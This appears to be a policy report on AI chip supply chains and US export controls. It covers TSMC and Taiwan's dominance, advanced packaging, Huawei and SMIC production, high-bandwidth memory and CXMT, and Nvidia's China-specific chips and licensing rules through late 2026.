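| 2027 (forecast in 2024) | 7 nm and finer | 54% | 21% | TrendForce |
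| 2030 (forecast in 2025) | "Advanced" nodes | 55% | 28% | TrendForce |
| 2032 (forecast in 2024) | Logic below 10 nm | 47% | 28% | Semiconductor Industry Association |

Forecasts suggest that Taiwan probably has about 60 to 65 per cent of the world's capacity at 7 nanometres and finer in late 2026. The world total used for this inference includes TSMC's Arizona fab, Samsung and Intel. TrendForce seems to have become less confident that Taiwan's share will fall rapidly. In 2024 it expected the share to fall to 54 per cent by 2027, but in 2025 it expected about the same share in 2030.

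Taiwan's share of advanced chipmaking capacity depends on which chips count as advanced. Van Gerven reports in *Taiwan continues to dominate the leading edge* that TrendForce once put the share at 68 per cent for processes at 16 or 14 nanometres and finer, and at about 80 per cent for processes that use EUV.

AI accelerators depend on TSMC more than Taiwan's share of capacity suggests, because Nvidia and most of its competitors use TSMC. Samsung and Intel both had 2-nanometre products on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But node names are a poor guide to performance, and neither company has TSMC's volume. EMSNow's *Strong AI Momentum to Drive 24.8% Growth in Foundry Revenue in 2026* reports that TrendForce expected TSMC's capacity at 5 and 4 nanometres and finer to stay full throughout 2026, while Samsung gained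 orders. If TSMC stopped production, Samsung and Intel would have little chance of replacing it quickly.

TSMC is also moving some production to the United States. The company says in Newswav's *TSMC says global chip market to hit $1.5 trillion by 2030* that its first Arizona fab has yields comparable to those in Taiwan. EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) reports that TSMC broke ground on the fifth phase of the planned expansion on 4 December 2026. Arizona is due to start making 3-nanometre chips in the third quarter of 2027, several years after Taiwan did.

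### Advanced packaging as a second bottleneck

A finished processor must still be connected to its memory. In a process called CoWoS (short for "chip on wafer on substrate"), TSMC places the processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory side by side on an interposer, a thin layer whose very fine wiring carries far more data between the chips than a circuit board could. TSMC then attaches the assembly to a base that connects it to the rest of the computer.

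Errors at this stage are expensive because they can ruin parts that already work. If a package contains two processor chips and eight memory stacks, and each has a 99 per cent chance of being attached correctly, about 90 per cent of the packages will work (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90).

TSMC does about 90 per cent of this work, by Akimitsu's count. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a paper on enforcing international AI agreements, reports that no other company offers comparable scale or yield. Nvidia takes about 60 per cent of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, according to *TSMC's $265B Arizona Bet Reshapes Global AI Hardware Race* (Hart, 2026). IDC's *Foundry 2.0* (2026) puts TSMC's target for 2026 at 125,000 wafers a month. At that 60 per cent share, Nvidia would take 75,000 of them, leaving 50,000 for all other customers.

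Packaging is probably easier to replicate than leading-edge fabrication, because it doesn't need EUV machines and because specialist companies already do simpler versions of it. TSMC expects its CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, which would make it about 19 times as large in five years. No company could expand leading-edge fabs at that rate. For now, though, accelerators with American-made processors still depend on CoWoS lines in Taiwan, because TSMC expected to start work on its first Arizona packaging plant only in 2026. This limits how much the Arizona fabs can improve American supply security.

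### How the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC

Huawei designed its own phone and AI chips but relied on TSMC to make them. Its orders made up about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, but TSMC could keep supplying it because the chips contained too little American content to fall under US rules.

On 15 May 2020 BIS changed the foreign direct product rule to cover chips that Huawei designed and a foundry made with American equipment. TSMC stopped accepting Huawei's orders and ended shipments by mid-September. In August BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so Huawei could not get around it by buying standard products.

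Huawei announced that production of its Kirin phone processors would stop on 15 September. Its revenue fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold its Honor phone brand. TSMC's revenue grew by about a quarter that year, as other customers took up the capacity Huawei had used. The balance of costs strongly favoured the United States, partly because of a worldwide chip shortage.

Export controls kept Huawei from producing new advanced phone chips for about three years. In August 2023 it released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose processor SMIC had made at 7 nanometres using immersion DUV machines and multipatterning. SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre product was a chip for mining cryptocurrency, which is much simpler to make. TSMC had started making 7-nanometre chips in 2018, so SMIC was about five years behind.

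### TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators

In October 2024 analysts took apart one of Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerators and found a processor die (a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer) made by TSMC. TSMC had made a matching chip for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and stopped supplying the company. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei, but BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. The later Ascend 910C uses two, so 2 million dies could supply up to 1 million accelerators.

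The case exposed a weakness in controls that depend on the identity of the customer. A foundry receives a design from one company and may never learn who will use the chips. In January 2025 BIS issued a rule that puts more responsibility on foundries. Under the rule, BIS presumes that any logic chip made at 16 or 14 nanometres or below is a controlled AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if an approved or authorised company designed the chip. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packaging company must confirm that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. BIS allows higher limits from 2027 for chips without high-bandwidth memory.

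A foundry can estimate a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the transistor density of the process. A 600-square-millimetre die with 90 million transistors per square millimetre has about 54 billion, well over the limit. The count includes every die in the package, so a customer can't avoid the rule by dividing a large processor into several smaller dies.

In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own export control list. The listing gave its government a legal basis, separate from the American rules, for stopping sales to them.

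### How many accelerators SMIC can make

SMIC and Huawei do not publish their output of advanced chips, so all figures are estimates. Industry estimates from 2025 put SMIC's capacity at about 45,000 to 50,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and similar nodes by the end of that year. According to Hart, SMIC's best stable process is one to two generations behind TSMC's. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported that the yield of Huawei's newest AI chips had risen to nearly 40 per cent, from 20 per cent a year earlier.

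An Ascend 910C accelerator has two dies, each of about 6.7 square centimetres, and about 80 dies of that size fit on a wafer. If 40 per cent work, a wafer provides 32 good dies, enough for 16 accelerators before packaging losses. At that rate, 10,000 wafers a month would supply about 1.9 million accelerators a year.

Published forecasts are much lower. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range. These plans included dies that Huawei already had in stock. If every accelerator used two dies, 1.6 million dies would be enough for 800,000 accelerators.

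A reasonable estimate for 2026 is therefore 600,000 to 800,000 accelerators, if Huawei meets its plans. Making 600,000 would take about 37,500 wafers at the reported yield, or 3,100 a month, which is less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated capacity. Either something else is limiting production, or the estimates of capacity and yield are too high. SMIC also has to make phone chips and supply other customers, and Huawei may not have enough high-bandwidth memory for more accelerators.

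### What a disruption in Taiwan would cost

Washington could cut off Huawei without stopping TSMC's other production, but a blockade, war or major earthquake could stop supplies to everyone, including the American companies that depend most on TSMC. In September 1999 an earthquake cut power to the Hsinchu Science Park, a centre of Taiwan's chip industry, for six days. Memory prices tripled, and shares in several large American technology companies fell by 18 to 40 per cent over the following month.

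The Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that if every foundry in Taiwan stopped for a year, the foundries would lose $42 billion in revenue and makers of phones, computers, cars and other devices would lose $490 billion. The estimate assumes that device makers lose sales in proportion to the share of their chips that comes from Taiwan. If the stoppage were permanent, replacing the lost capacity elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

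These figures are now too low, because they predate the boom in AI chips. TSMC alone earned nearly three times $42 billion in 2025. At the same rate of growth, device makers' losses would be about $1.4 trillion. That is probably an overestimate, because an accelerator is a larger share of a server's cost than a processor is of a phone's, so a given value of missing chips would stop fewer sales of finished products.

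Other estimates cover the whole economy. One US government analysis put the cost of a Chinese blockade at up to $2.5 trillion. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a blockade would cost about $5 trillion in its first year and a war about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. Its war scenario assumes that the United States joins the fighting, that chip supplies from Taiwan stop and that trade with China collapses. Output falls by 40 per cent in Taiwan, 16.7 per cent in China and 6.7 per cent in the United States. Much of that loss would come from trade and financial markets, so it is a poor measure of the value of the chips alone.

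### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

Some Taiwanese officials and foreign analysts call Taiwan's chip industry a "silicon shield". They argue that China would be reluctant to attack because its manufacturers need Taiwanese chips, and that the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. China imported more than $100 billion of chips from Taiwan in 2021.

The argument gives Taiwan a reason to keep its best technology at home. Its deputy foreign minister, Francois Wu, said in December 2025 that Taiwan would keep making the most advanced chips on the island and remain "indispensable" (Taipei Times, 2025). The government also refused an American request to move 40 per cent of the island's chip capacity to the United States (Tom's Hardware, *Taiwan rejects possibility of transferring 40% of the island's semiconductor capacity*). In July 2026 the economy minister, Kung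 Ming-hsin, said that TSMC had announced 16 fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and that the United States would never build as many (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026).

Matthew Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, doubts that the "silicon shield" exists, because Chinese leaders may not weigh losses the way people in democracies expect. A government that considers unification essential might accept an enormous economic loss. The peace that has held since commentators began using the term around 2000 is weak evidence for the shield, since American military power and the difficulty of an invasion also deter China.

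Export controls may also weaken Taiwan's "silicon shield". China has less to lose from a halt in production at TSMC if its leading technology companies already can't buy TSMC's best chips, and each new SMIC production line also reduces the potential loss. China still buys many less advanced chips from Taiwan, so some of the deterrent remains. American dependence on Taiwan will also fall as TSMC expands in Arizona, although the United States will probably need Taiwan for most of its advanced chips into the 2030s.

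## High-bandwidth memory: three suppliers and a limit on Chinese AI chips

The AI accelerators Huawei plans to produce in 2026 would use less than a tenth of SMIC's estimated capacity for advanced logic chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) probably explains part of the gap. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the world's HBM, and since December 2024 they have needed an American licence to sell it to Chinese companies. Almost two years later, Chinese chip designers still could not get enough advanced memory to raise their output, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

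### Why a fast processor waits for memory

An AI model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has too many to keep on the processor, so the accelerator stores them in memory and fetches them as it calculates. Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory can deliver each second:

bandwidth = number of data connections × bits per second on each ÷ 8

HBM3E, the generation that brought in most HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, has 1,024 data connections per stack. Each carries at least 9.2 billion bits a second, according to the Hungarian hardware report *2026 végén indul a CXMT HBM3E tömeggyártása* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). Multiplying the two numbers and dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes gives about 1,200 gigabytes a second per stack.

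The largest HBM3E stacks hold 36 gigabytes, so reading a full one at 1,200 gigabytes a second takes 0.03 seconds. If a language model fills an accelerator's memory and the processor must read every parameter to produce each word, the model can write at most 33 words a second for one user, even with a processor twice as fast. Operators can use each reading to serve many users at once, but the accelerator then needs extra memory to keep track of each conversation.

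### How a stack is built

An HBM maker first makes DRAM dies on wafers, as it would for other computer memory. It then thins the dies, runs vertical connections through them, stacks them and bonds them together. A base die at the bottom of the stack links the memory to the processor. The HBM3E made by CXMT, China's largest DRAM producer, has eight memory layers with about 3,000 vertical connections each, or about 24,000 per stack.

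A bad bond can ruin a whole stack, so small losses at each layer compound. If 70 per cent of eight-layer stacks worked and bonding caused all the failures, each layer would have to bond successfully 95.6 per cent of the time (0.956⁸ ≈ 0.70). At that rate, only about 58 per cent of 12-layer stacks would work.

For CXMT, though, the memory dies seem harder to make than the stacks. HardverFokusz.hu puts the company's yield at about 30 per cent in the front end, where it makes the dies, and 70 per cent in the back end, where it stacks and packages them. Multiplied, these give an overall yield of 21 per cent, consistent with the 20 to 30 per cent Reuters reported. The breakdown comes from one small website, but if it is right, controls on the tools CXMT needs to make better DRAM also hold back its HBM.

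The base die may become another obstacle. Samsung makes the base die for HBM4, the generation after HBM3E, on its own 4-nanometre logic process, according to the Korean news report *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'* (박, 2026). SMIC's most advanced established process is about 7 nanometres, so a Chinese version of HBM4 might have to use a less advanced base die. If SMIC made that die, the memory would compete with accelerators for SMIC's wafers.

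Samsung also used a newer DRAM process for HBM4 than its competitors did for their first versions. Each data connection runs at 11.7 billion bits a second, 22 per cent faster than the 9.6 billion that 박 gives as the maximum for HBM3E. HardverFokusz.hu lists HBM3E speeds of up to 12.4 billion, so the improvement depends on which products are compared.

### Three suppliers in a seller's market

Samsung has been catching up with SK Hynix. The table shows Counterpoint Research's estimates of each company's share of HBM revenue, as 박 reports them.

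| Company | Second quarter 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 64% | 58% | 50% |
| Samsung | 15% | 21% | 33% |
| Micron | not given | 21% | 18% |

The last column adds up to 101 per cent because of rounding. Samsung began shipping HBM4 commercially in February 2026. It expected HBM4 sales to more than triple in the third quarter and to make up well over 60 per cent of its HBM revenue in the second half of the year (Chen, 2026, *Samsung sees tripled HBM4 sales in 3Q26*). Counterpoint thinks Samsung could lead the market in 2027.

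More competition between the two South Korean companies does little to help China, because both need American licences to supply it. The two still held a combined 83 per cent share in the second quarter, and Micron, the third supplier, is American. Koopmanschap and Barten include the HBM makers among the few suppliers through which governments could track, or even halt, AI chip production under an international agreement.

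Demand for AI has made all kinds of DRAM scarce. DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was nearly $200 billion, 369 per cent higher than a year earlier, according to Counterpoint figures in the Chinese news report *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (凤凰网, 2026). Shipments grew by only about 4 per cent. If that growth is also year on year, the average price was about 4.5 times its level a year earlier (4.69 ÷ 1.04). Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) gives a similar revenue total of more than $192 billion, up 24.5 per cent from the previous quarter.

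DDR, the standard memory in servers and PCs, contributed more to that increase than HBM did. DDR revenue rose by 500 per cent, while HBM revenue nearly doubled. Counterpoint attributes much of the DDR growth to AI agents, which need more general-purpose processors alongside the accelerators. AI data centres used to have four accelerators for every general-purpose processor and now have about two. Each general-purpose processor in Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks also comes with 1.5 terabytes of DRAM, nearly three times as much as in the previous generation.

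The price of HBM3E fell in the year to the second quarter, according to 李 in *三星2026年Q2夺回DRAM全球第一，市占39%重登王座*. Memory makers therefore had more reason than before to use their wafers for ordinary DRAM. Demand for HBM4 may reverse that, but Counterpoint does not expect the main new memory fabs to start production until 2028. Meanwhile, customers are competing more for supply than for low prices.

The shortage also reduces what the United States and its allies lose by keeping HBM from China. The Next Platform's *US Curbs HBM Exports To China* argued that Nvidia, AMD and other accelerator makers would buy any memory China could not. In 2026 those customers want more than the three suppliers can make, so losing a Chinese order costs a supplier much less than it would in a slump.

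### The control of December 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) requires a licence to send certain high-bandwidth memory to China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, or to supply it to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere else. The bureau announced the control on 2 December 2024, and exporters had to comply from 31 December. By default, officials refuse applications for Chinese companies and approve those for most foreign-owned companies operating in China.

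The control applies to South Korean memory through the foreign direct product rule (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors*, 2024). BIS considers American tools so common in fabs that it presumes any integrated circuit was made with at least one. The United States could therefore restrict exports by SK Hynix and Samsung without waiting for South Korea to pass a matching law.

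The rule sorts HBM by its bandwidth per unit of area:

bandwidth density = bandwidth ÷ area

Exporters always need a licence to send China HBM with a bandwidth density of 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre or more. Below that threshold, they may qualify for an exception. A 100-square-millimetre stack at the threshold would deliver 330 gigabytes per second, little more than a quarter of HBM3E's bandwidth. To fall below the threshold, an HBM3E stack would have to cover more than 364 square millimetres, nearly half the area of the largest processor dies.

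A supplier cannot avoid the rule by dividing the same memory into smaller stacks, because the rule limits bandwidth per unit of area, and bandwidth and area would fall together.

The exception is for foreign companies that package chips in China. The exporter must be headquartered in the United States or an allied country and must ship the memory directly to the packaging site. Sales through distributors do not qualify, and the finished product must normally stay below the limits for controlled AI processors. If the packaging company is not from the United States or an approved country, it must send the finished products back to the exporter, who counts the memory stacks in them. For a shipment of 10,000 stacks, a difference of more than 100 between the number shipped and the number returned counts as a warning sign. The exporter must resolve the difference before sending more, or report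 it to BIS within 60 days.

Once a manufacturer has built HBM into another product, the controls on that product apply instead of the controls on HBM itself. BIS reasoned that those controls adequately address the risk, but that is true only if buyers cannot remove the memory and use it in a more powerful chip.

### Why memory came two years after processors

The October 2022 controls covered finished AI processors and the tools for making advanced chips, but they did not stop a Chinese company from buying HBM separately and packaging it with its own processor. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) describes the memory control as closing a gap in the 2022 and 2023 rules.

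That gap mattered more as Huawei found ways to obtain processor dies. SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips by 2023, and TSMC unknowingly made many more dies for Huawei before October 2024. Each die still needed memory to become a useful accelerator, so BIS could control HBM to limit what Huawei did with the dies it already had.

The delay gave Chinese companies two years to buy HBM legally, and the rule allowed them another four weeks after its announcement. Any stock they built would have postponed the effect of the control. By the autumn of 2026, whatever stock they had was no longer enough to meet their needs. Reuters' sources said Chinese chipmakers were increasingly buying HBM through unofficial channels, where it can cost several times the normal price.

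### What CXMT can make

CXMT began developing HBM3E as early as 2024. In August 2026, The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making it in small quantities, which could ease a key constraint on Chinese AI processors. CXMT has since sent samples to several Chinese chip designers. In late October, one of Reuters' sources said CXMT expected to start limited production within two months.

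Reports differ on when CXMT will begin mass production of HBM3E. HardverFokusz.hu says it is due at the end of 2026, while Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* puts it in 2027 at the earliest. Risk production is a trial run that a company makes before it has proved its process. The later date fits better with Reuters' account of a limited start and low yields.

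Reuters' sources put CXMT's yield at 20 to 30 per cent, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. SK Hynix would therefore finish 2.3 to 3.5 times as many stacks if both companies started the same number. CXMT is sending customers a second version meant to improve the yield. One source said CXMT's HBM3E would cost more than comparable foreign products.

In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3. Samsung is already selling HBM4, so CXMT is at least one generation behind in commercial production and perhaps two behind in performance.

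CXMT has plenty of money for development. It had 9 per cent of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter, or about $18 billion. But the very high price of ordinary DRAM also makes HBM an expensive choice, because a wafer on which most of the HBM fails could have produced ordinary DRAM instead. CXMT's decision to go ahead anyway fits with the Chinese government's push for domestic alternatives to Nvidia's processors.

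### From memory stacks to accelerators

A simple calculation shows how many accelerators a supply of memory allows:

accelerators = working stacks ÷ stacks per accelerator

The table shows the results for accelerators with four, six or eight memory stacks, before packaging losses. The last column gives the results if CXMT supplies all the memory at a yield of 25 per cent.

| Stacks per accelerator | Accelerators from 1 million working stacks | Working stacks for 600,000 accelerators | Stacks CXMT would have to start |
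|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 250,000 | 2.4 million | 9.6 million |
| 6 | 167,000 | 3.6 million | 14.4 million |
| 8 | 125,000 | 4.8 million | 19.2 million |

Huawei reportedly plans to make 600,000 Ascend 910C accelerators in 2026. Each has eight memory stacks, so they would need 38.4 million working memory dies if every stack had eight layers. A manufacturer with SK Hynix's yield would have to start 6.9 million stacks instead of 19.2 million.

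By comparison, 10,000 SMIC wafers a month could supply processor dies for about 1.9 million accelerators a year. At eight memory stacks per accelerator, those would need about 15 million stacks. CXMT has only just started making HBM3E, so it is very unlikely to produce that many soon.

Memory therefore looks like the tighter limit. The estimates of SMIC's capacity and yield could be too high, but reports from Chinese chip designers also suggest that memory is the main constraint. Huawei, Cambricon, MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX raised the prices of their AI chips by 20 to 50 per cent as memory costs made it harder to increase production. *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026) reports that Cambricon's latest sales missed expectations as chip supply tightened, though that could also reflect a shortage of processor dies.

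Part of the shortage would exist without the export control. DRAM prices have risen everywhere, and American companies are also competing for HBM. The high prices in unofficial channels are better evidence of the control's effect, because companies that could order directly from SK Hynix or Samsung would have little reason to pay those prices.

### How much time the control buys

The memory control arguably now limits Chinese accelerators more than any other American chip control. SMIC found a way to make 7-nanometre processors without EUV, but Chinese designers still can't get enough memory for them. The control also affects every Chinese accelerator that uses HBM, regardless of who designed it or where its processor dies came from.

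The argument that restricting HBM buys only a short delay rests on CXMT's speed. The company sent samples about two years after starting development, whereas China has spent far longer on lithography and still has no working chip made with EUV. CXMT's low yield may also improve quickly, since the yield of Huawei's AI processors roughly doubled in a year. If CXMT managed the same, it could supply memory for twice as many accelerators from the same number of wafers.

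CXMT could weaken the control without catching up with SK Hynix. A large supply of memory that performs like HBM3 would let Huawei and others make many more accelerators, even if each was slower than a foreign one with HBM4. Chinese accelerator production could therefore recover years before the quality of the chips does.

Memory will probably remain a serious limit on Chinese AI chips through 2027. CXMT would need much better yields and much higher production to remove that limit sooner, and American controls already restrict its access to some of the most advanced tools. After 2027, the export control on high-bandwidth memory may mainly keep Chinese accelerators a generation or more behind in bandwidth.

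## Nvidia's AI chips: controlling the finished product

Controls on tools, foundries and memory limit the AI chips China can make. Since October 2022 the United States has also limited the finished AI chips China can buy, most of which come from Nvidia. It has tightened and loosened these limits several times. In January 2026 it made it possible to sell China a chip that, by the US government's own measure, was nearly seven times as powerful as one it had blocked in April 2025.

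### Why most buyers choose Nvidia

Nvidia has about 86 per cent of the market for AI accelerators. It started out making graphics processors, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. AI models use the same kind of arithmetic, and Nvidia has since added circuits that multiply blocks of numbers in a single step.

Nvidia's software discourages customers from switching to other chips. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a free programming system that works only with its own chips, and researchers have written AI code for it ever since. A company that switches to another accelerator may have to rewrite and retune programs that already work.

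Nvidia also sells the connections between chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of accelerators, which constantly exchange results, so slow links leave processors idle. Nvidia developed its own chip-to-chip link, NVLink, and in 2020 bought Mellanox, a maker of data-centre networks. It now sells racks in which 72 accelerators work almost like a single processor.

AMD makes comparable chips and Google designs its own, so buyers in most countries have some choice. But these companies are American too, so a Chinese buyer that cannot get a licence for Nvidia's chips has no other foreign source of accelerators of similar quality.

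### Why a chip is harder to control than a machine

The United States has strong authority over the first sale of Nvidia's chips, because Nvidia is an American company and TSMC makes the chips with American tools. Tracking the chips afterwards is much harder. Each of ASML's machines goes to a known factory that will need ASML's engineers for years, but Nvidia sells millions of accelerators through server makers, distributors and cloud companies. A server with eight H100s, the chip that led the market in 2023, weighs about 130 kilograms, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can run for years without a visit from Nvidia.

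A customer can also use a chip without owning it. A developer in Shanghai can rent accelerators in Malaysia over the internet without any hardware entering China.

Inspectors have a better chance of finding a data centre built to train a leading model than a single server. Such training takes many thousands of chips in one place, and 100,000 H100s draw about 70 megawatts before counting cooling or other equipment.

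### How the United States measures a chip

The main American threshold is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number in the calculation. Chips work faster with shorter, less precise numbers, and multiplying by the bit length largely cancels that advantage. The H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers:

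- 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800
- 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The limit in the American rules is 4,800, so the H100 scores 3.3 times that. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 2,400, half the limit.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the rules

Under the October 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence for China if it scored at least 4,800 on this calculation and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and links of exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800 and later the H800, which had slower links but calculated as fast as the A100 and H100.

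| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | American rule for sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,000 | Licence since 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,000 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | Licence since 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | Licence since October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Licence since April 2025 |
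| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Licence, case by case since January 2026 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 1,800 | 8,000 | Licence, normally refused |

Good engineers could work around the H800's slower links between chips. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test, which brought the A800 and H800 under the export controls. It also began to consider performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area in square millimetres, so that customers could not get the same computing power from more small, efficient chips. Exporters had to notify BIS before selling some chips just below the main threshold, according to *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*.

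A lower tier of the 2023 rule started at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 for chips with a density of 3.2 or more. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9 (2,368 ÷ 814), so it narrowly avoided both limits. Nvidia cut the H20's processing power but gave it faster memory than the H100, so a model generating text for one user could run at least as fast on the H20 as on the H100.

The 2023 rule also required a licence to send controlled chips to any company headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the last days of the Biden administration. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* explains that exporters then asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance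 on 31 May that it did.

### The H20's ban and return

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, mostly for chips it had made or ordered and could not easily sell elsewhere.

The administration reversed its position in July, and in August it agreed to license the H20 in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

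### The January 2026 policy

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's processing power and 43 per cent more memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

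The limits are just above the specifications of some chips already on sale. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, exceeds both limits. The policy covers only chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, so it would not cover another Nvidia chip designed to fall just below the thresholds.

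An exporter also has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or use foundry capacity needed to make similar or better chips for American users.
- The Chinese customer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment in the United States.

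If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send at most 500,000 to China. The capacity condition looks hard to meet, since TSMC has little room to spare on the lines that make H200s. BIS relies on exporters to certify that they comply, though it can check their figures.

The case-by-case policy applies only to exports from the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to pass through the United States first. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the government can then collect a 25 per cent tariff on them. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the charge is an import tariff.

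BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' data centres abroad. Tencent could therefore get a licence for H200s in Shenzhen more easily than for the same chips in Singapore.

### What China approved and what Nvidia sold

By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent had approval for 150,000 and Alibaba for 75,000. None of the approved chips had shipped by then.

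A New York Times investigation found that the department had approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. Some had ties to companies on American blacklists or to suppliers of China's military. Tencent and Alibaba are themselves now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. These links raise doubts about how carefully officials checked the buyers, though they do not show that the military would have used the chips.

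Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan. At an assumed price of $25,000 to $30,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved.

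Kress did not explain the halt, but Beijing's import restrictions may be enough to account for it. Reuters reported in early November that around 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because China had not approved large-scale imports. Several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. At the same assumed price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion to $18 billion, far more than the sales Nvidia reported for the quarter. Nvidia may have recorded some of those sales at other times or under other customers, or the 600,000 estimate may be too high.

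### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that covers some of the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule. The rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on shipments.

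The rule took effect on 19 November. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of more than 12 million:

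12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

About 333 B200s would reach the same total. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 total 32 million, or 2.7 times the threshold. The rule therefore allows small rentals but covers clusters well below the size needed for a leading model.

Operators have to add together data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips. Data centres that already provided more than the threshold must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or risk losing access to further exports. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, thinks some of BIS's claims about whether those earlier arrangements were legal could be challenged.

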